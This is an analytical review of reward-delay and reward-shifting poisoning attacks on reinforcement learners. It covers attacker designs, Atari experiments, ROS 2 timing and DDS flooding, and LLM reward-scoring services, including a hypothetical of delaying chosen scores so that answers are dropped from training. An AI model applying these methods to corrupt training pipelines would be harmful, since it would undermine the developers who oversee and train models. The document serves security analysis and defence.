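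Attacks on a learner that has finished training are easier to plan. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also treats the attacker's problem as a decision process, but for a victim whose policy never changes. It shows that this process isn't much larger than the victim's environment, so standard methods can compute the best attack efficiently. That attacker doesn't need to remember earlier steps, whereas a delay attacker has to keep track of the stored rewards from step to step, and the state of its decision process also includes the victim's whole Q-network.

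Zhang and colleagues' work is the closest precursor. Their attacker's state includes the learner's Q-table, and its action is a number to add to the current reward. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, as Sarkar and colleagues later did. Attackers trained from scratch failed to achieve every target action in any of four experiments, while a strategy designed by hand achieved them all. They suspected that the trained attacker explored too little to find target states that the learner rarely visited. Training that started from the hand-designed strategy worked much better. A delay attacker that learns from scratch could have the same problem, so simple hand-written rules are worth considering too.

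### A stand-in reward for untargeted attacks

The attacker's own Q-network needs a reward to learn from. The obvious choice is the attacker's actual goal, which for an untargeted attack is to minimise

$$\sum_a \tilde\pi(s,a)\,Q_T(s,a).$$

Here $\tilde\pi(s,a)$ is 1 for the action that the attacked learner takes in state $s$ at the end of training and 0 for every other action. $Q_T$ is the Q-function the learner would have learned without the attack. The attacker wants the final policy to choose actions that have low values under $Q_T$.

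None of this is available during training, because the final policy doesn't exist yet and the properly trained learner may never exist. The attacker could score itself once at the end, but it would learn very little from a single score after many thousands of choices, a case of delayed reward in Watkins's sense. Zhu's framework separates a cost for the final state from a running cost at each step. Sarkar and colleagues in effect replace the final cost with a running one, using a stand-in reward that the attacker can compute immediately.

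To compute it, the attacker first simulates the learner's next update, using transitions it has recently delivered. Call the simulated network $\hat Q_{t+1}$. A softmax then turns its values for the current state into probabilities, with higher values getting higher probabilities:

$$\hat\pi_{t+1}(s_t,a) = \frac{e^{\hat Q_{t+1}(s_t,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\hat Q_{t+1}(s_t,a')}}$$

The stand-in reward is

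$$R_t = -\sum_a \hat\pi_{t+1}(s_t,a)\,Q_t(s_t,a).$$

In words, the attacker takes the learner's policy after the simulated update, rates it by the learner's values before the update, and reverses the sign. Suppose a state has two actions, with current values of 2 and 1:

| Values after the simulated update | Probability of each action | Stand-in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.27 and 0.73 | −1.27 |
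| 2 and 1 (no change) | 0.73 and 0.27 | −1.73 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | −1.88 |

The attacker scores best when the update reverses the learner's ranking and worst when it strengthens it. (In a Q-table one update changes only one entry, but in a network it can move both values at once.)

Sarkar and colleagues expect this to help the attacker in two ways. If successive Q-functions keep conflicting, the learner makes no lasting progress, and if the learner happens to reach a good estimate, the attacker gains by spoiling it at the next step.

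The score has a weakness because it depends on the learner's current values, which may be wrong, rather than the true ones. Suppose the first action is truly better, but the attack has already pushed its value down to 1 and the other's up to 2. An update that restores the correct ranking now gives the attacker a score of −1.27, which is higher than the −1.73 for leaving the wrong ranking in place, so the attacker is rewarded for undoing its own success. The score therefore encourages constant change in the learner's ranking, which probably stops the learner from settling on a good policy but doesn't necessarily make the final policy bad.

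The score also depends on how high the values are overall. If the current values were −3 and −4, reversing the ranking would earn 3.73 instead of −1.27. An attacker that plans ahead therefore gains by delivering low rewards that lower all the learner's values, even though lowering every value equally doesn't change the learner's choices.

The simulated update also differs from the learner's real one, which uses a random batch from the replay buffer. This difference may help the attacker. The latest reward is unlikely to be in the next random batch, so the attacker usually couldn't tell from the learner's real update whether it had just chosen well. A simulated update on recent transitions gives the attacker feedback on its recent choices, but it exaggerates their immediate effect.

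### The targeted version

In a targeted attack, the attacker has a set of acceptable actions $f(s)$ for each state $s$. The attack succeeds in a state if the learner's highest-valued action there is in $f(s)$. If the attacker has no preference in a state, every action is acceptable.

The stand-in reward for this goal compares the learner's policy before and after the simulated update. Write $\pi_t$ for the softmax of the current values, and let

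$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{a \in f(s_t)} \log \pi(s_t,a).$$

This is the cross-entropy between the policy and the target, which is smaller when the acceptable action has a higher probability. The attacker's reward is

$$R_t = \operatorname{sign}\big(H(\pi_t) - H(\hat\pi_{t+1})\big).$$

So the attacker gets 1 if the update moves the learner towards the target, −1 if it moves the learner away, and 0 if nothing changes. With the values 2 and 1 again and the second action as the target, the target's probability is 0.27, so $H$ is 1.31. An update to 2 and 1.5 raises the probability to 0.38 and lowers $H$ to 0.97, which gives the attacker a reward of 1. An update to 1 and 2 would lower $H$ to 0.31 and change the learner's preferred action, but the attacker would still get a reward of 1.

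The sign keeps the attacker's rewards within a fixed range however large the learner's values become, which tends to make Q-learning more stable. But the attacker learns nothing directly about which reward would move the learner furthest, and it needs that information if the store holds only a few useful rewards.

Zhang and colleagues solved a similar problem differently. Their true goal was also all-or-nothing: at each step, the learner's Q-table either agreed with the target policy or didn't. They replaced this goal with a measure of how far the best unwanted action was ahead of the best wanted one, summed over all the target states. This measure keeps the size of the gap and covers states that the learner isn't currently visiting. It suits a small table, but nobody could list all the target states of an Atari game. Sarkar and colleagues' version needs only the learner's current state.

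When a state has several acceptable actions, the formula can penalize the attacker even though the learner has become more likely to choose one of them. Suppose a state has three actions, and the first two are acceptable and have probabilities of 0.4 each. Then $H$ is 1.83. If the probabilities change to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the chance of an acceptable action rises from 0.8 to 0.95, but $H$ rises to 3.10 and the attacker gets −1. This didn't affect the target states in the experiments, where the only target was "do not move".

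### A simple rule

Sarkar and colleagues also tried a targeted attack in which the attacker doesn't learn. In each target state, the attacker checks the learner's greedy action, the one with the highest current Q-value. It delivers the highest stored reward if that action is a target action and the lowest if it isn't. In all other states, it delivers a random stored reward.

A Q-learner sometimes explores by acting at random, so it doesn't always take the greedy action. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to choose B in the one-state task, and the learner currently values A more but tries B while exploring. Under the rule, the attacker delivers the lowest stored reward, because the greedy action is still A. The learner then records a poor reward for B, the action the attacker wants it to prefer. Likewise, when B is greedy and the learner tries A, it records the high reward for A.

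Sarkar and colleagues write that the attacker gives a high reward when the learner "acts in a way that is preferred by the attacker". This suggests that the reward depends on the action the learner takes, but in their formula it depends on the greedy action. The difference matters most early in training, when DQN learners usually explore a lot and the formula's reward has little to do with the action stored with it. Later, most actions are greedy, so the two versions deliver nearly the same rewards.

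Using the action taken would also let an attacker work without reading the Q-network. The attacker would need to read only the states, actions and rewards, as in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It would still need some way to recognise target states. In their experiments, Sarkar and colleagues did this with a separate network they had trained without any attack.

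The reward poisoning attack in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), another paper on wireless networks, uses a similarly simple rule. The attacker reverses the sign of the reward or shrinks it whenever the learner's estimated Q-value rises above a threshold. This attacker can punish good performance at any time, whereas a delay attacker can do so only if the store contains a low reward.

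### Running out of useful rewards

The following calculations, which are not from Sarkar and colleagues, use the one-state task again. In that task, the attacker had an unlimited supply of both rewards, so it was able to swap the two values, making them 9 for A and 10 for B.

The attacker can deliver no more 1s than the learner has earned by taking A, the only action that earns them. Suppose the learner comes to prefer B and takes A on only 5% of steps, when it explores. In every 100 steps it then earns five 1s and takes B 95 times. Even if the attacker delivers every 1 after B, the average reward recorded with B is only $5/95$, or about 0.053, and the reward recorded with A is always 0. The fixed-point equation then gives B a value of $0.053/(1-0.9)$, about 0.53, and A a value of 0.9 times that, about 0.47.

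So the reversal remains, but both values and the gap between them are about one nineteenth as large as before. The same happens if the learner takes A on 95% of steps, because it then earns few 0s and the attacker has to deliver many of the 1s with A.

| Share of steps on which the learner takes A | Average reward recorded with A | Average reward recorded with B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
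| 95% | 0.95 | 1 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The middle row still assumes a very large store. With a small store, a chance run of Bs can use up the 1s even when the learner takes both actions equally often, as happened at step 4 of the earlier table. If the attacker always has eight rewards to choose from, including the newest, and rewards never expire, it lacks the reward it needs on one step in eight. The values are then 8 for A and 8.75 for B. Expiry would make shortages more common.

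Zhang and colleagues prove that a reward poisoning attacker can force a target policy on a Q-learner if it can change each reward by more than a certain amount, which is 0.95 for B in the one-state task. Turning a 1 into a 0, or a 0 into a 1, changes the reward by 1, so an attacker who could do this at every step would succeed. A delay attack can make changes of the same size and direction, but not at every step.

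Each row of the table describes a learner with a fixed policy. A learner that changes its policy as it trains may never reach the last row, or may not stay there. If both values start at zero and the learning rate is small, the first 1s go to B, the learner starts to prefer B, and the values settle near 0.47 and 0.53. The result is different if the learner first chooses between A and B by coin toss, until A's value is 9 and B's is 10, and then starts to take B on 95% of steps. B's rewards almost stop, and the learner updates B nineteen times as often as A. B's value therefore drops below A's, which has hardly moved, and the learner goes back to A. By then most new rewards are 1s, and the attacker has few 0s to push A's value down again.

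In Pong, one of the two games in the experiments, the player gets 1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, and 0 on every other step. A rally usually lasts much longer than eight steps, so with δ = 8 the store will often contain only 0s, which makes the highest and lowest stored rewards the same. The attacker can choose between different rewards only during the few steps after each point.

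## How much damage did the attacks do in experiments?

When Sarkar and colleagues delayed rewards by at most eight steps, their learner scored about −21 in Pong and about 0 in Breakout, the lowest possible scores in those games. A trained attacker was hardly better at lowering scores than one that delivered stored rewards at random or one that made every reward eight steps late. Training did help when the goal was to make the learner take a particular action. Other researchers who tested late rewards without an attacker found much less harm, even in Breakout.

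### The set-up

In Pong, the learner controls a paddle and plays against the computer until one side has 21 points. Its score is its points minus the computer's, so −21 means it lost every point. In Breakout, the learner bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and scores whenever a brick breaks.

The learner and the attacker were both Double DQNs with a duelling network. A Double DQN uses one network to choose the best action in the next state and another to estimate its value, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. A duelling network estimates how good a state is separately from how much better each action is than the others. Neither change affects how the learner pairs rewards with actions, so there is no obvious reason why either would protect it from the attacks.

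The attacker trained in parallel with the learner, so it had to find out which rewards did damage while the learner was learning the game. Sarkar and colleagues compared the attacker with two baselines. Random delivery picks any stored reward at each step, and fixed delay delivers every reward exactly δ steps late. After each training episode, they recorded the learner's total reward in test episodes.

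### Untargeted attacks

The learner learned both games well when rewards came on time. Under every untargeted attack, its test scores stayed near the minimum.

A Pong player that presses buttons at random also loses nearly every point. A score near −21 therefore shows that the learner learned nothing useful, but it doesn't show that the attacker taught it to play badly. It also says little about which attack is strongest, since no attack could push the score any lower. (When the attacker had to keep rewards in order, the trained attack did beat its random baseline.)

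Sarkar and colleagues also doubled δ to 16 and were surprised that the attack became only slightly more effective, but the same limit applies here, because the scores had almost no room left to fall. Shorter delays would have been more informative, but the researchers report no results for δ below 8, so their experiments don't show how late a reward has to be before learning fails.

They also attacked a network that had already learned to play. Its score fell quickly (they describe the fall as exponential), and the baselines again did about as much damage as the trained attack. This is in one respect stronger evidence than the first experiment, because a learner that never improves may just be slow, while a falling score suggests the late rewards destroyed skills the network already had. A system that keeps learning while in use could therefore lose what it has learned.

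The damage could also have come from resuming training. A network that resumes training often starts with an empty replay buffer and may play worse for a while even if its rewards arrive on time. The paper's text doesn't describe a run with undelayed rewards that would rule this out.

### Targeted attacks

The target action in both games was "do not move", and Sarkar and colleagues measured

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{visits to target states in which the learner takes a target action}}{\text{all visits to target states}}.$$

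A state counts as a target state if the network trained without an attack would not choose a target action there. The success rate therefore measures how often the learner stands still when a good player would do something else.

| Method | Success rate in both games |
|---|---|
| Trained attack | Well above the best baseline, and rising as training went on |
| Simple rule | High |
| Random delivery and fixed delay | Flat, or slightly falling in Pong |

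The paper's text gives no percentages for any of these. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the baselines' success to chance. Pong has six possible actions and Breakout has four, so a player choosing at random would stand still on about 17% of steps in Pong and 25% in Breakout.

In the test games, however, a failed learner always takes its highest-valued action rather than choosing at random. If its values hardly depend on what is on the screen, it keeps repeating one action, and its success rate is close to either 0 or 100%. Many failed runs might average out near chance, but a single run could have any success rate, so the number of runs matters a good deal.

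"Do not move" is also an easy target, because the success rate ignores what the learner does outside the target states, so a learner that never moves scores 100%. The results are good evidence that an attacker can push a learner towards one action. A general targeted attack would make it take different actions in different states, which could be much harder, and Sarkar and colleagues didn't test that.

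The attack may have worked in Pong because the learner loses points. The reward store there usually contains only 0s, but a bad player loses up to 21 points per game, and each loss gives the attacker a −1 to use. Suppose the next few states are target states and the attacker follows the simple rule. If the learner's greedy action is to move, the attacker delivers the −1. If the greedy action is to stand still, the attacker delivers a 0 and keeps the −1, which expires if the learner goes on standing still. The learner then receives penalties for moving but few for standing still, although standing still loses the points. This explanation is an inference from the rule, and Sarkar and colleagues did not test it.

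Doubling the delay bound δ to 16 did not change the trained attack's success rate in either game. A longer bound gives the attacker more time to use each −1, so a lack of time probably did not limit the attack.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Sarkar and colleagues tested two games and one family of algorithms, and they report their results only as curves, apart from a few approximate scores. They don't state in the text how many training runs lie behind each curve, or mention error bars. In deep reinforcement learning, two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different scores. Luck is unlikely to explain the untargeted results, where a learner that normally plays well ended up at the minimum in both games, but it is a more serious concern when comparing success rates.

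It's also unclear how long eight steps are. The experiments used the "NoFrameskip-v4" version of the games, in which each action lasts for a single frame unless other software repeats it. Researchers commonly add a standard wrapper from OpenAI that does this, usually for four frames per action. Sarkar and colleagues don't say whether they used one. At 60 frames per second, an eight-step delay lasts about 0.13 seconds if each action takes one frame and about 0.53 seconds if it takes four.

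Sarkar and colleagues presented the attack at the GameSec conference in October 2022, and no independent replication seems to have appeared in the four years since. The attack has also had little influence on how researchers classify threats. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey of attacks and defences by Wu, Wang and colleagues, sorts attacks by whether they alter states, actions, rewards or models, and has no separate category for timing.

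### Late rewards without an attacker

The closest thing to a replication is an experiment by Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, that delayed rewards to imitate ordinary faults. They delayed every reward by a constant number of steps, from 0 to 100. They tested two learners, D4PG and DMPO, on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. They trained each learner for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds.

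In general, performance fell significantly only when the delay reached 100 steps, although the humanoid got worse at much shorter delays. Delays in the observations or actions did more harm, even though they lasted at most 20 steps. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that the learner can still credit a late reward to the action that led to it.

This fits the theory if the reward due can still be inferred from the later state. It often could be in a walking task, because the reward depends on posture and speed, which change little from step to step once the walk is steady. D4PG also adds up the rewards from several steps in each update, which can help with short delays. If an update adds up five rewards and each arrives two steps late, the sum for an action still includes that action's own reward, along with two earlier ones. But this can't explain why the learner tolerated delays of dozens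 of steps.

Lane following resembles these tasks more than it resembles Pong, and when delays are short it is close to the case where they do no harm. A constant delay may therefore harm a real car less than the Atari results suggest.

In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) ran a test much closer to that of Sarkar and colleagues. They delayed rewards by 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps, first in small artificial tasks with eight states and eight actions. Longer delays clearly hurt every deep learner in these tasks. Ordinary Q-learning with a table gave similar results, so neural networks can't be the only cause.

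They then trained three deep learners, including DQN, on four Atari games for ten million steps, with five random seeds per setting. Scores fell most in Qbert and often didn't fall at all in Breakout. For DQN in Breakout, the effect of the delay did not correlate with its effect in the artificial tasks.

| Test | Tasks | Constant delay | Runs per setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Pong, Breakout | 8 steps | Not stated | Almost no learning in either game |
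| Rajan and colleagues | Breakout, Qbert, Beam Rider, Space Invaders | Up to 8 steps | 5 | Often none in Breakout, largest in Qbert |
| Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | Four simulated control tasks | Up to 100 steps | 5 | Mostly small below 100 steps, but larger for the humanoid |

Two groups delayed every reward in Breakout by eight steps and got conflicting results. One found that DQN learned almost nothing, while the other often found no effect.

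The length of the delay can't explain the difference. Rajan and colleagues count ten million steps as 40 million frames, so their eight-step delay lasted 32 frames, which is at least as long as Sarkar and colleagues' eight steps. Rajan and colleagues' scoring method probably doesn't explain it either. They averaged the score over all of training, so a learner that took much longer to improve would have scored lower.

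The amount of training might explain it. Sarkar and colleagues count training in episodes, and episodes of Breakout are short when the agent plays badly. If their runs were much shorter than ten million steps, a modest slowdown could have looked like complete failure. Software differences might also explain it, since Rajan and colleagues found that the same settings gave different results in two versions of one library.

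Rajan and colleagues describe their runs in more detail, so their result should probably count for more on this point. A constant delay of eight steps does not reliably stop DQN from learning Breakout. They did not test rewards that arrive in random or chosen order, and Sarkar and colleagues' experiments are still the only evidence on those delays in these games.

### Why would eight steps ruin Pong?

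The Pong result is also surprising, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. The shot that wins a point comes dozens of frames before the point itself, because the ball has to cross the screen. A learner that can assign credit across that gap should be able to handle eight more steps, which reduce the value of the point by only about 8% at a typical discount factor of 0.99. Rajan and colleagues explain that a few more steps made little difference in Breakout because the game already has long delays between actions and rewards. They didn't test Pong, but the same argument seems to apply to it.

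One hypothesis is that the Pong screen loses the information the learner needs. In Breakout, the ball is often still on its way back from the wall eight steps after it breaks a brick, which suggests that a reward is due. In Pong, the ball disappears after a point, and for a moment the screen looks much the same whoever won it. The score at the top shows the totals but not who won the last point, and a stack of four images doesn't reach back eight steps to the end of the rally.

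If the late reward arrives on such a screen, Pong becomes much like the one-state task. If the learner wins 5% of points, the average late reward on that screen is $0.05 - 0.95 = -0.9$. The learner reaches the same screen after a win and after a loss, so it values the moments before each almost equally. If rewards arrived on time, the two values would differ by 2.

However, this doesn't fully explain a score of −21. A learner that expects a reward of −0.9 at the end of every rally should prolong rallies, because discounting makes later losses count for less. If returning the ball adds 60 steps to the rally, for instance, a discount factor of 0.99 cuts the expected loss almost in half. But if the learner started winning more than half of its points, the average late reward would become positive, and it would gain by ending rallies quickly, even by losing them. The hypothesis therefore predicts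 mediocre play and a score around zero.

A missing discount factor might account for the rest. The pseudocode in the appendix to Sarkar and colleagues' paper leaves it out, although the formula in the main text includes it. This may just be a mistake in the write-up. But if their program left it out too, the learner would gain nothing by delaying a loss and would have no reason to return the ball.

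Shorter delays would help test the hypothesis. If the learner sees a stack of four images, the stack still includes the end of the rally after a delay of one to three steps, so a delay that short should do far less harm than a delay of eight. Another test would be to keep the eight-step delay but show on the screen who won the last point, much like the lamp in the one-state task. If the missing information is the problem, the learner should then be able to learn the game.

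## Who could delay a reward in a real system?

A reward can arrive late only if time passes between the event it scores and the learner receiving it. Ordinary simulators return the reward immediately. The systems exposed to delay attacks are those where a separate program calculates the reward from sensor readings or user behaviour while the learner keeps running.

Suppose an online shop uses an algorithm that learns which products to recommend. A customer may buy something hours after seeing it. If the shop's records link each sale to the recommendation that led to it, a delayed record only slows learning. If the algorithm instead credits each rise in total sales to its latest recommendations, anyone who can delay the sales records can make it credit the wrong ones.

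### ROS 2 and its executors

Sarkar and colleagues had robots in mind, particularly those that use ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. Despite the name, ROS 2 is a set of libraries that a robot's programs use to exchange messages. These programs, called nodes, each do one job. In lane following, one node might send out camera images, another might compute the reward from them, and a third might run the learner. When a message arrives, the node runs a function called a callback to handle it. A part of ROS 2 called the executor decides which callback runs next.

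According to the ROS 2 documentation page *Executors*, the standard executors handle messages roughly in order of arrival as long as the callbacks keep up. When the callbacks fall behind, messages wait in a separate queue for each topic, or named channel. The executor can check only whether a topic has messages waiting, so it goes through the topics in turn, and a newer message on one topic can overtake an older message on another. The page lists the lack of control over callback order as one reason these executors don't suit real-time work. A newer executor handles events in order of arrival, but its queue can grow without limit if the computer is overloaded.

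Rewards can therefore fall behind without an attacker. Suppose a camera sends 30 images a second and the reward callback takes 50 milliseconds to process each one. Images arrive every 33 milliseconds, so the delay grows by half a step with each reward. If the queue keeps every image, the rewards are more than eight steps late within a second. A short queue would drop images instead, and some steps would get no reward.

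### Could an attacker replace the executor?

The first kind of access that Sarkar and colleagues assume is control of the scheduling policy. They say an intruder in the ROS software could get it by swapping the executor. Such a swap is realistic. *Executors in ROS 2*, a presentation from the ROS developers' conference, ROSCon, describes the executor as "intended to be extended". The Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source software for self-driving vehicles, offers an alternative executor that installs as a separate package without changes to ROS 2's core libraries. Its users set the priority of each group of callbacks in a single file. Since engineers change schedulers for good reasons, Sarkar and colleagues are probably right that a malicious one could go unnoticed for a long time.

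It's harder to see why this attacker would be limited to delays. An executor takes the data waiting for a callback and passes it to the callback, so a malicious executor in the reward node could alter the camera data first. It also runs in the same process as the code that computes the reward. Process isolation, which Sarkar and colleagues argue makes it hard to write to memory, only protects one process from another, so it does not protect a node from its own executor.

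The assumption that the attacker can delay rewards but not change them therefore suits a weaker intruder better, such as one who can change priorities but not install code, or one who can only slow the reward node by overloading the computer or the network. A stronger intruder might still choose delay because it is harder to notice. Every delivered reward is genuine, so it passes any check for impossible values, and the delay looks like ordinary lag.

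### Does the attacker need to read the learner's memory?

The second kind of access is the ability to read the learner's Q-network and latest transition. Sarkar and colleagues suggest two ways to get it. One is to break into the kernel, the core of the operating system, but an attacker who controls the kernel can usually also write to memory, which Sarkar and colleagues assume the attacker cannot do. The other is to use a side channel, working out what a program is doing from traces it leaves, such as which parts of the processor's cache it has used. They cite earlier work that used this method to track autonomous vehicles.

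Tracking a Q-network would take much more work. A standard DQN for Atari games has about 1.7 million parameters, and training keeps changing them. Sarkar and colleagues gave their attacker the network directly, so their experiments don't show that an attacker could get it through a side channel fast enough.

Most of their attacks need far less:

| Attack | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Nothing about the learner or the rewards |
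| Random delivery | Nothing about the learner or the rewards |
| Simple rule | The stored rewards, which states are targets, and the learner's preferred action |
| Trained attack | The stored rewards, the latest transition and the whole Q-network |

An attacker who only wants training to fail doesn't need to read memory, because delaying rewards by a fixed amount or delivering them at random lowered scores about as much as the trained attack did.

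A fixed delay is the easier of the two crude attacks because it needs only a slow reward node, but the evidence that it works is the weakest. Rajan and colleagues often found no effect from it in Breakout. Random delivery needs control over individual messages, which an attacker doesn't get just by overloading a computer.

### How much delay can an outsider cause?

In *Abusing DDS Discovery* (2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues measured how much an attacker could slow down a ROS 2 system without replacing its executor or reading its memory. The attacker needs only a legitimate identity on the robot's messaging network, and uses it to send large numbers of the routine messages that ROS 2 programs use to find one another. Handling these messages takes time that the robot's own programs need.

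The test system was drone software that detects and tracks objects. With three attackers, the time from input to output rose from 60 milliseconds to over 140. In a stress test with five attackers and a busier processor, it rose from 35 milliseconds to over 250. Xu and colleagues saw the slowdown with both messaging systems they tried. An attack from another computer added 15 to 20 milliseconds more than one from the same computer.

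They give 30 to 50 cycles a second as a typical speed for a control loop, so one step lasts between 20 and 33 milliseconds. The added delays convert as follows:

| Test | Added delay | Steps at 30 per second | Steps at 50 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone tracking, three attackers | Over 80 ms | 2.4 | 4 |
| Stress test, five attackers | Over 215 ms | 6.5 | 10.8 |

Only the stress test comes near the eight steps that Sarkar and colleagues used. But even without an attack, the normal latency of 60 milliseconds is two or three steps, so a learner that paired the newest output of such a pipeline with its newest action would already be matching outputs to the wrong actions.

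The study did not involve rewards or learning, so it shows only that an attacker can cause delays of about the right length. The attack also slows the whole pipeline. If the learner gets its states from the same overloaded software, states and rewards may both arrive late and still match each other. Rewards are mispaired only if they are delayed more than the rest of the transition. This could easily happen if computing the reward takes an extra processing step, but Xu and colleagues did not test it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that late states and actions also cause problems.

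### Do ROS 2's security features help?

ROS 2 can encrypt messages, check who sent them and restrict what each program may do, but this protection is off by default. Operators turn it on with a set of tools called SROS 2, or "Secure ROS 2". Even then, a program with faulty security settings starts without protection unless the operator has chosen strict enforcement.

SROS 2 makes the attack harder because a stranger can't simply join the robot's network. But it doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over an authorized program. In that case, SROS 2 makes the delay worse because the robot has to do cryptographic work on the extra traffic. In one test with two attackers, Xu and colleagues measured a latency of 193 milliseconds with SROS 2 on and 63 milliseconds with it off.

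### Language models with a separate scoring service

Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, and they increasingly run reward computation as a separate service. The model writes an answer, another program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These systems mostly use methods other than Q-learning, but a score stored with the wrong answer would distort their training too.

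Cost is one reason for the separation. When Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reserved four graphics processors for scoring in *RollArt*, they found them busy only 7.4% of the time. Their system therefore sends the scoring to a cloud service that runs only when needed. Alibaba used the system for a week to train a large model on more than 3,000 processors.

The delays are far longer than on a robot. *DistRS* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes training at ByteDance in which a model writes code for graphics processors. The scoring service has to compile each program, which takes tens of seconds, and then run it. Some scoring requests take several minutes.

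Yet long delays cause little mispairing here, because the training program has to send the service each answer to be scored, and the score comes back as the reply to that request. Ding's *Reward Loop* describes this design in verl, a widely used training library, where a function call carries the answer and returns the score. Many calls run at once, and the library puts the scores in the same order as the answers, regardless of which call finishes first.

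The answer also doesn't change while it waits for its score, unlike the state of a moving car. In ByteDance's system, training on a batch cannot start until the service has returned every score in it. The task that Zhu and colleagues analysed had 2,048 answers per batch, and one late score can hold up the whole batch. An attacker who delays scores therefore wastes time and computing power but doesn't corrupt what the model learns.

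Other systems avoid waiting for the whole batch but still keep each score with its answer:

- Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Relax*, store the answer and the reward as separate fields of one record. If the reward is late, its field stays empty until it arrives.
- In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), which trains models to use software tools, the program that collects experience puts the state, action and reward into the queue as a single entry.
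- RollArt sends off each finished trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a task, as soon as it is complete, and adds it to the training buffer once it has a score.

### What could still go wrong with late scores?

RollArt discards trajectories started by an outdated version of the model. An attacker who could delay chosen scores might therefore keep those answers out of training by making them too old to use. Every remaining answer would have its correct score, but the model would learn from a biased selection. For example, delaying the scores of careful answers would leave fewer rewarded examples of them in training. This is an inference from the design, and Gao and colleagues do not report that it has happened.

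A second risk comes from how programs handle errors. In one of Ding's examples, a language model judges the answer, and the program records a score of 0 if it can't read the judge's reply. If a system treated a missing reply the same way, a delay would turn a good answer's score into a 0. An attacker who controlled only the timing could then replace a real reward with a false one, rather than just putting the real one in the wrong place.

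Programming mistakes could also pair scores with the wrong answers. If a library matches scores to answers by their position in a list, and a faulty scoring function leaves out one result, every later score could go to the wrong answer. Checking that the two lists have the same length would catch this.

The company that runs a scoring service would gain little from delaying rewards, since it could return false scores instead. Delay is more useful to someone who shares the company's network or computers and can slow its replies but not change them.

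### Has anyone done it?

Nobody seems to have publicly reported a reward delay attack outside the laboratory, whether on a robot or a language model. There also seems to be no documented case of a language model's training going wrong because late scores were matched with the wrong answers.

Developers may not be looking for such faults. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* compares sixteen open-source libraries in which the model keeps producing answers while training runs. Its seven points of comparison include how each library handles answers from an outdated version of the model, but not how it matches scores to answers. A mispaired reward also produces no crash or error message. The learner learns badly, and engineers would usually suspect the settings or the reward function before the timing.

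## Do time stamps stop the attack?

A transition normally has no field for when its reward was earned, so a learner can't tell a mispaired reward from a correct one. In 2022, Sarkar and colleagues tested a defence that added a time stamp to each reward but used the stamps only to check that rewards came in the right order. It failed, and in Pong the attacked learner still lost nearly every point. Comparing each stamp with the time of the transition that receives the reward would have exposed the attack they describe, although nobody seems to have tested this.

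### What an order check allows

Sarkar and colleagues call secure time stamping of sensor data a "minimal level of security" that a learner can easily add. The learner checks the time stamp on each incoming reward and raises an alarm if it is older than the previous one. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed must therefore deliver rewards in order. This restricted form is called the reward shifting attack. The attacker can delay rewards for a limited time and drop some of them, but it cannot deliver the reward from step 3 after the one from step 5.

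The rule takes away much of the attacker's freedom, because when the attacker delivers a reward, it must give up every older one in the store. It can no longer save a −1 for whichever action it wants to discourage.

The order check cannot detect a constant delay, because if every reward comes eight steps late, the stamps still rise by one each time. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, a fixed delay of eight steps kept the learner from learning either game, and the order check could not have prevented this.

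### Algorithm 2

The appendix to their paper sets out the reward shifting attack as Algorithm 2:

1. After each of the learner's steps, the attacker puts the new reward into the store. It delivers nothing until the store holds eight rewards.
2. When the store is full, the attacker's Q-network picks a number from 1 to 4, called the drop index.
3. The attacker drops the oldest rewards up to that index and delivers the rest in their original order.
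4. The learner pairs the delivered rewards with its transitions, also in order, and trains on them.
5. The attacker scores its choice with the same stand-in rewards as in the general attack and trains its own network.

The attacker thus makes one choice from four options every eight steps, whereas in the general attack it picks a reward at every step.

Suppose the attacker drops the first three of eight rewards, where $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$.

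| Transition | Reward its action earned | Reward the learner stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $r_1$ | $r_4$ |
| 2 | $r_2$ | $r_5$ |
| 3 | $r_3$ | $r_6$ |
| 4 | $r_4$ | $r_7$ |
| 5 | $r_5$ | $r_8$ |
| 6, 7, 8 | $r_6$, $r_7$, $r_8$ | Not stated |

The learner receives the stamps 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 in order. If the car steered towards the kerb at step 4, the learner attributes the resulting low reward to its action at step 1.

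(The number of dropped rewards is slightly uncertain. The algorithm drops everything "from index 0 to i", which makes five rewards for an index of 4 if the oldest reward has index 0.)

### What happens to the leftover transitions?

Five rewards leave three of the eight transitions without one, and Sarkar and colleagues don't explain what the learner does with those three. It might discard them or assign them rewards of zero. In either case, the next eight rewards would start with transition 9, and no reward would ever be more than a few steps out of place.

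Alternatively, transitions 6 to 8 might wait for the next delivery. If the attacker drops three rewards again, the next one to arrive is $r_{12}$, which the learner pairs with transition 6, so the error grows from three steps to six. It grows by three more steps every time the store fills, so after 800 steps the learner would be pairing rewards with actions from about 300 steps earlier. It would also have 300 transitions waiting for rewards, which it could notice simply by counting them.

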